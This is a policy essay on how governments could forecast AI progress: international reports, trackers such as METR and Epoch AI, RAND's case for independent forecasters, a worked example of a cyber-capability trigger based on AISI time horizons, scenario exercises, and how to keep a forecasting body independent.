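The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads a writing team of more than 30 people, advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. China is among the nominators, but the United States, where most frontier developers are based, is not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on drafts, but the writers had full control over the text. The report doesn't recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for so many governments to take part.

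This edition uses new scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. It concludes that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically. This fairly reflects what experts believe, but an official can't tell from it how much to spend on preparing for each possibility.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes how OECD researchers combined trend analysis with other foresight methods to build scenarios ranging from a plateau to faster progress. The researchers deliberately gave no probabilities for the scenarios, and found too little evidence to rule any of them out.

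The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to summarise the evidence every year. The panel covers a wider range of subjects than the report by Bengio and colleagues, who narrowed their report partly to avoid duplicating this kind of work.

An annual report is too slow for tracking capabilities. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. On 8 May, METR published an 80 percent time horizon of just over three hours for Mythos. If "reliably" means 80 percent of the time, the February figure was too low by a factor of six within about three months.

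Legislators do read these reports. A House of Lords Library briefing, for example, cites both the *International AI Safety Report* and AISI's trends report when discussing whether people could lose control of AI. Examples of an international panel changing a decision are much harder to find. None of the panels has a right to see unreleased models.

### Trackers and standing forecast panels

Epoch AI publishes data on computing power, training costs and benchmark scores, which other organisations use in their own work. For instance, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled relied on a version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI therefore influences decisions indirectly, through the evidence that others give governments.

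Epoch AI's independence has come into question once. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI later published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had, so the money didn't stop it from releasing an unwelcome result. Contributors and readers should still have known about the funding from the beginning.

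Standing panels such as LEAP have practice at assigning probabilities and learning from the results, which most evaluators lack. Because LEAP surveys the same groups repeatedly, it can also show when opinions change. Such work can reach governments through the Forecasting Research Institute's contribution to the *International AI Safety Report*. But the panel as a whole sees no private data, and LEAP is a three-year project.

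| Institution | Evidence from inside companies | Main skill | Independence | Route into decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Good, but others can cut it off | Testing models | Part of the British government | Briefs the prime minister |
| CAISI | Some, by agreement | Testing models | Part of the US administration | Through the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | Legal right to demand it | Enforcement; short of specialists | Part of the European Commission | Can act itself |
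| *International AI Safety Report* | None of its own | Reviewing research | Many governments; writers control the text | Informs governments, recommends nothing |
| METR | Deep, with a company's permission | Testing and measurement | Takes no company money, but companies can redact | Indirect |
| Epoch AI | Little | Measurement | OpenAI has funded some work | Indirect |
| LEAP | None as a panel | Prediction | High | Indirect |

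Connecting these institutions would probably be easier than building one that does everything. AISI could show its confidential results to a small panel of proven forecasters every quarter and ask them to predict the next quarter's. The panel would publish its probabilities but not the results behind them. After a year or two, the public would know how accurate the panel was, and whether seeing private data had made it more accurate than LEAP.

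### RAND's case for independent forecasters

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers are relying on immature forecasting methods. Few forecasts are both specific enough and old enough to show who is good at forecasting AI progress. Benchmarks stop being useful within a couple of years, outsiders have no continuous view of what AI models can do, and hardly anyone checks the most influential forecasting models. Meteorologists, by contrast, have spent decades improving competing weather models and can check them against the weather every day.

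Sarma and colleagues' main example is Biological Anchors, the brain-based forecasting model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Several people wrote thoughtful criticisms of its assumptions, but they found no systematic attempt to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test how much the answer changes under other assumptions. They also cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

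Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they are predicting. Besides FrontierMath, they point to Meta, which entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking but released a substantially different version to the public. Forecasters and laboratory staff also share friends and incentives, so they can easily make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues would therefore spread the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships. RAND has an interest here, because the review names it among the organisations whose work funders should expand, but the case for independence doesn't depend on RAND getting any of the money.

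To check existing forecasts, they recommend that independent teams rerun the influential models, build rival ones, and look for circumstances in which the leading forecasts would fail. To find good forecasters, they want frequent tournaments on questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months. In an earlier contest, from 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and were still doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. A panel made up only of people who are good at predicting elections and wars might therefore underestimate AI progress.

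The review also recommends much more frequent monitoring. If transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments won't be enough. Sarma and colleagues compare this monitoring to quantitative finance, where analysts follow many imperfect signals at once, update quickly and watch for breaks in a trend. For AI, the signals would include time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

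Governments should decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. The review suggests two triggers: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both triggers could be close to being met. At the pace METR reported in November, the best models' time horizon would grow from one working week to two by around March 2027. Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development led by Claude had reached 26 percent by August. Neither measure exactly matches the review's wording, so a government would have to define the triggers before adopting them.

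Sarma and colleagues don't want the triggers to start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and policy has hardly changed. People argue about what a milestone means even after it happens, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Xavier instead proposes that stricter controls or independent reviews begin automatically once a system crosses a threshold, but hasn't tested the idea in practice.

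Whether a trigger should work automatically probably depends on what it starts. A compulsory briefing or an extra round of testing can safely be automatic, because a false alarm wastes only some staff time. Halting a training run is much more serious, so ministers or legislators should have to decide on it.

Different policies also need different signals. According to the review, governments should base security measures on what a model can do, even before its release, but can base help for displaced workers on what happens in the labour market. They still have to build the payment systems for that help in advance, since this can take years. Sarma and colleagues accept that most of their proposals will come too late if the shortest timelines are right. They would go ahead anyway, because building forecasting institutions that prove unnecessary would do far less harm than lacking ones that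 are needed.

### A trigger, step by step

Suppose Britain wants its hospitals and power companies to be ready before AI can reliably carry out cyberattacks that would take a human expert 40 hours, and that getting ready takes nine months. If the time horizon doubles every D months, the programme has to start when the horizon reaches

T = 40 × 2^(−9/D)

With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, T is about 10.6 hours. The government might therefore adopt this rule:

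| Part of the trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | 80 percent time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks, for the best model in use inside any company |
| Threshold | 10 hours |
| Who checks | AISI, every month |
| Action | The nine-month programme begins, and ministers report to Parliament within 30 days |

The monthly check is important because a quarterly check could detect the crossing almost three months late, using up a third of the preparation time.

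An outdated trend would do even more damage. Using the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, the government would have set the threshold at 18 hours. If the horizon actually doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow from 18 hours to 40 in just over five months, when the programme would be little more than half finished. Officials would need to recalculate the threshold whenever AISI revised the trend.

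The indicator can also saturate, because AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't have measured an 18-hour horizon. Even the 10-hour threshold depends on just six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process per task to keep its results comparable. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

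A perfect score on six tasks says little about the seventh. A model that could do 80 percent of all such tasks would have a

0.8^6 = 0.26

chance of being able to do six randomly chosen ones, so AISI couldn't confidently distinguish it from a model that could do nearly all of them. A minister who didn't want to spend the money could argue indefinitely that nobody had proved the threshold was crossed.

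The rule should therefore treat a nearly perfect score as a crossing and require AISI to keep adding harder tasks, as it already does. Mythos Preview would then have set off the trigger in spring 2026. The programme would have been more than half complete by November, when Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks than in the previous six months combined.

The trigger can also fail because companies control the data. A company could withhold its best model from AISI or send an early version. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. The review's trigger on research automation would be even easier to avoid, because companies decide which work counts as automated.

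A company's temptation to hide a result depends on what crossing the threshold would trigger. Anthropic or OpenAI has little reason to hide a result if hospitals must then update their computers, but an obvious reason if the company must stop training. A government could treat a missing result as a crossing after, say, 14 days. This would cause some false alarms, which would be acceptable for hospital updates but hard to justify for a halt to training.

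### Rehearsing for different futures

Scenario exercises let officials practise decisions before they have to make them. The Centre for Future Generations published ten scenarios of how AI could affect society. It identified five themes, including that AI may accelerate its own progress and that a future without major disruption is unlikely. It also suggests that serious international cooperation may become possible only after a bad incident. The scenarios can't confirm these claims, because people who expect AI to be disruptive will tend to write disruptive scenarios. They are more useful for exposing gaps in a plan. An official reading them might notice, for example, that no ministry is responsible for responding to a sudden fall in office jobs.

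In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, and choose over several rounds what to research and which rules or agreements to make. Facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that were hard to maintain. The researchers believe the game teaches people how uncertain and complicated AI policy is.

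That is the facilitators' impression, and nobody seems to have measured whether playing the game improves officials' later decisions. A ministry could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning half of a group of officials to play now and the rest to play in six months, then asking independent judges to compare the plans both halves write in the meantime.

Even a forecast that reaches a senior official may not change policy. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but the administration continued to oppose strict regulation.

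### Parliaments, public computers and citizens' assemblies

Parliamentary foresight offices mainly help forecasts reach decision-makers. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government sends parliament a report on the long-term future once each term, and the committee prepares the reply, so elected politicians have to discuss the subject even when there is no crisis. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could do something similar for the US Congress. Neither body would have access to companies' internal information without new legal powers.

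Public computing helps researchers build technical skill. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which researchers can apply to use, has 5,448 advanced chips. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and researchers achieve 40 percent of that, the machine performs about 1.9 × 10^23 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws, would occupy it for about a year and a half. A run 1 percent as large would take just over five days.

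Universities therefore can't use such a machine to keep up with the frontier, but they can study scaling laws and train the people AISI and the EU AI Office need to hire.

Citizens' assemblies give a say to people who lack one. Organisers choose members of the public at random, usually balancing the group by age, sex and region, and the group hears from experts before making recommendations. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 citizens to discuss AI in this way. The best evidence that an assembly can affect a decision comes from Ireland, where an assembly recommended in 2017 that the constitutional ban on abortion be changed, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

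There is no reason to think that 60 randomly chosen citizens would predict AI progress well, but a citizens' assembly could answer two questions that forecasters have no special authority to decide: how probable a disaster must be before a government stops a training run, and how many jobs a country should be willing to lose for faster growth. A legislature could use the answers to set its triggers.

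### Can a new forecasting body stay independent?

Any such body would have to work closely with the companies whose progress it forecasts, because it would know much less without any contact with them. In May 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

Other cases are harder to defend. In September Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two. ARIA doesn't forecast AI, but a forecasting body would hold even more valuable secrets, so its leaders shouldn't be allowed to work for an AI developer at the same time.

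A forecasting body also shouldn't have to promote the industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help grow British companies that check AI systems, a business the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This may be good economic policy, but it might make the institute hesitate to publish a forecast that could frighten investors. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of this conflict.

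Governments can interfere as well. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter, and another prime minister could ask it to keep a similar one private. National statistics offices have a good solution. They announce publication dates in advance and release the inflation figures whether or not ministers like them. Fixed dates would also help AISI publish faster. For its first two years it shared its results mainly with the government and the companies, and it published its February estimate of the hacking trend only after testing two newer models that had overtaken it.

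Frequently published estimates can seem more precise than they are. When AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two models substantially exceeded the trend. The range measured how much the estimate depended on any single past model, not how likely the pace was to change. A forecasting body should publish a separate probability that the trend will break, and later report how often it was right.

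Dependence on goodwill is the hardest problem to solve from outside the United States. Parliament could require companies to let AISI test any model they sell in Britain, but that wouldn't cover a model that Anthropic or OpenAI used only in its American offices. Britain has more power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. To test most other frontier companies' internal models, a foreign institute would need both the company and the US government to cooperate.
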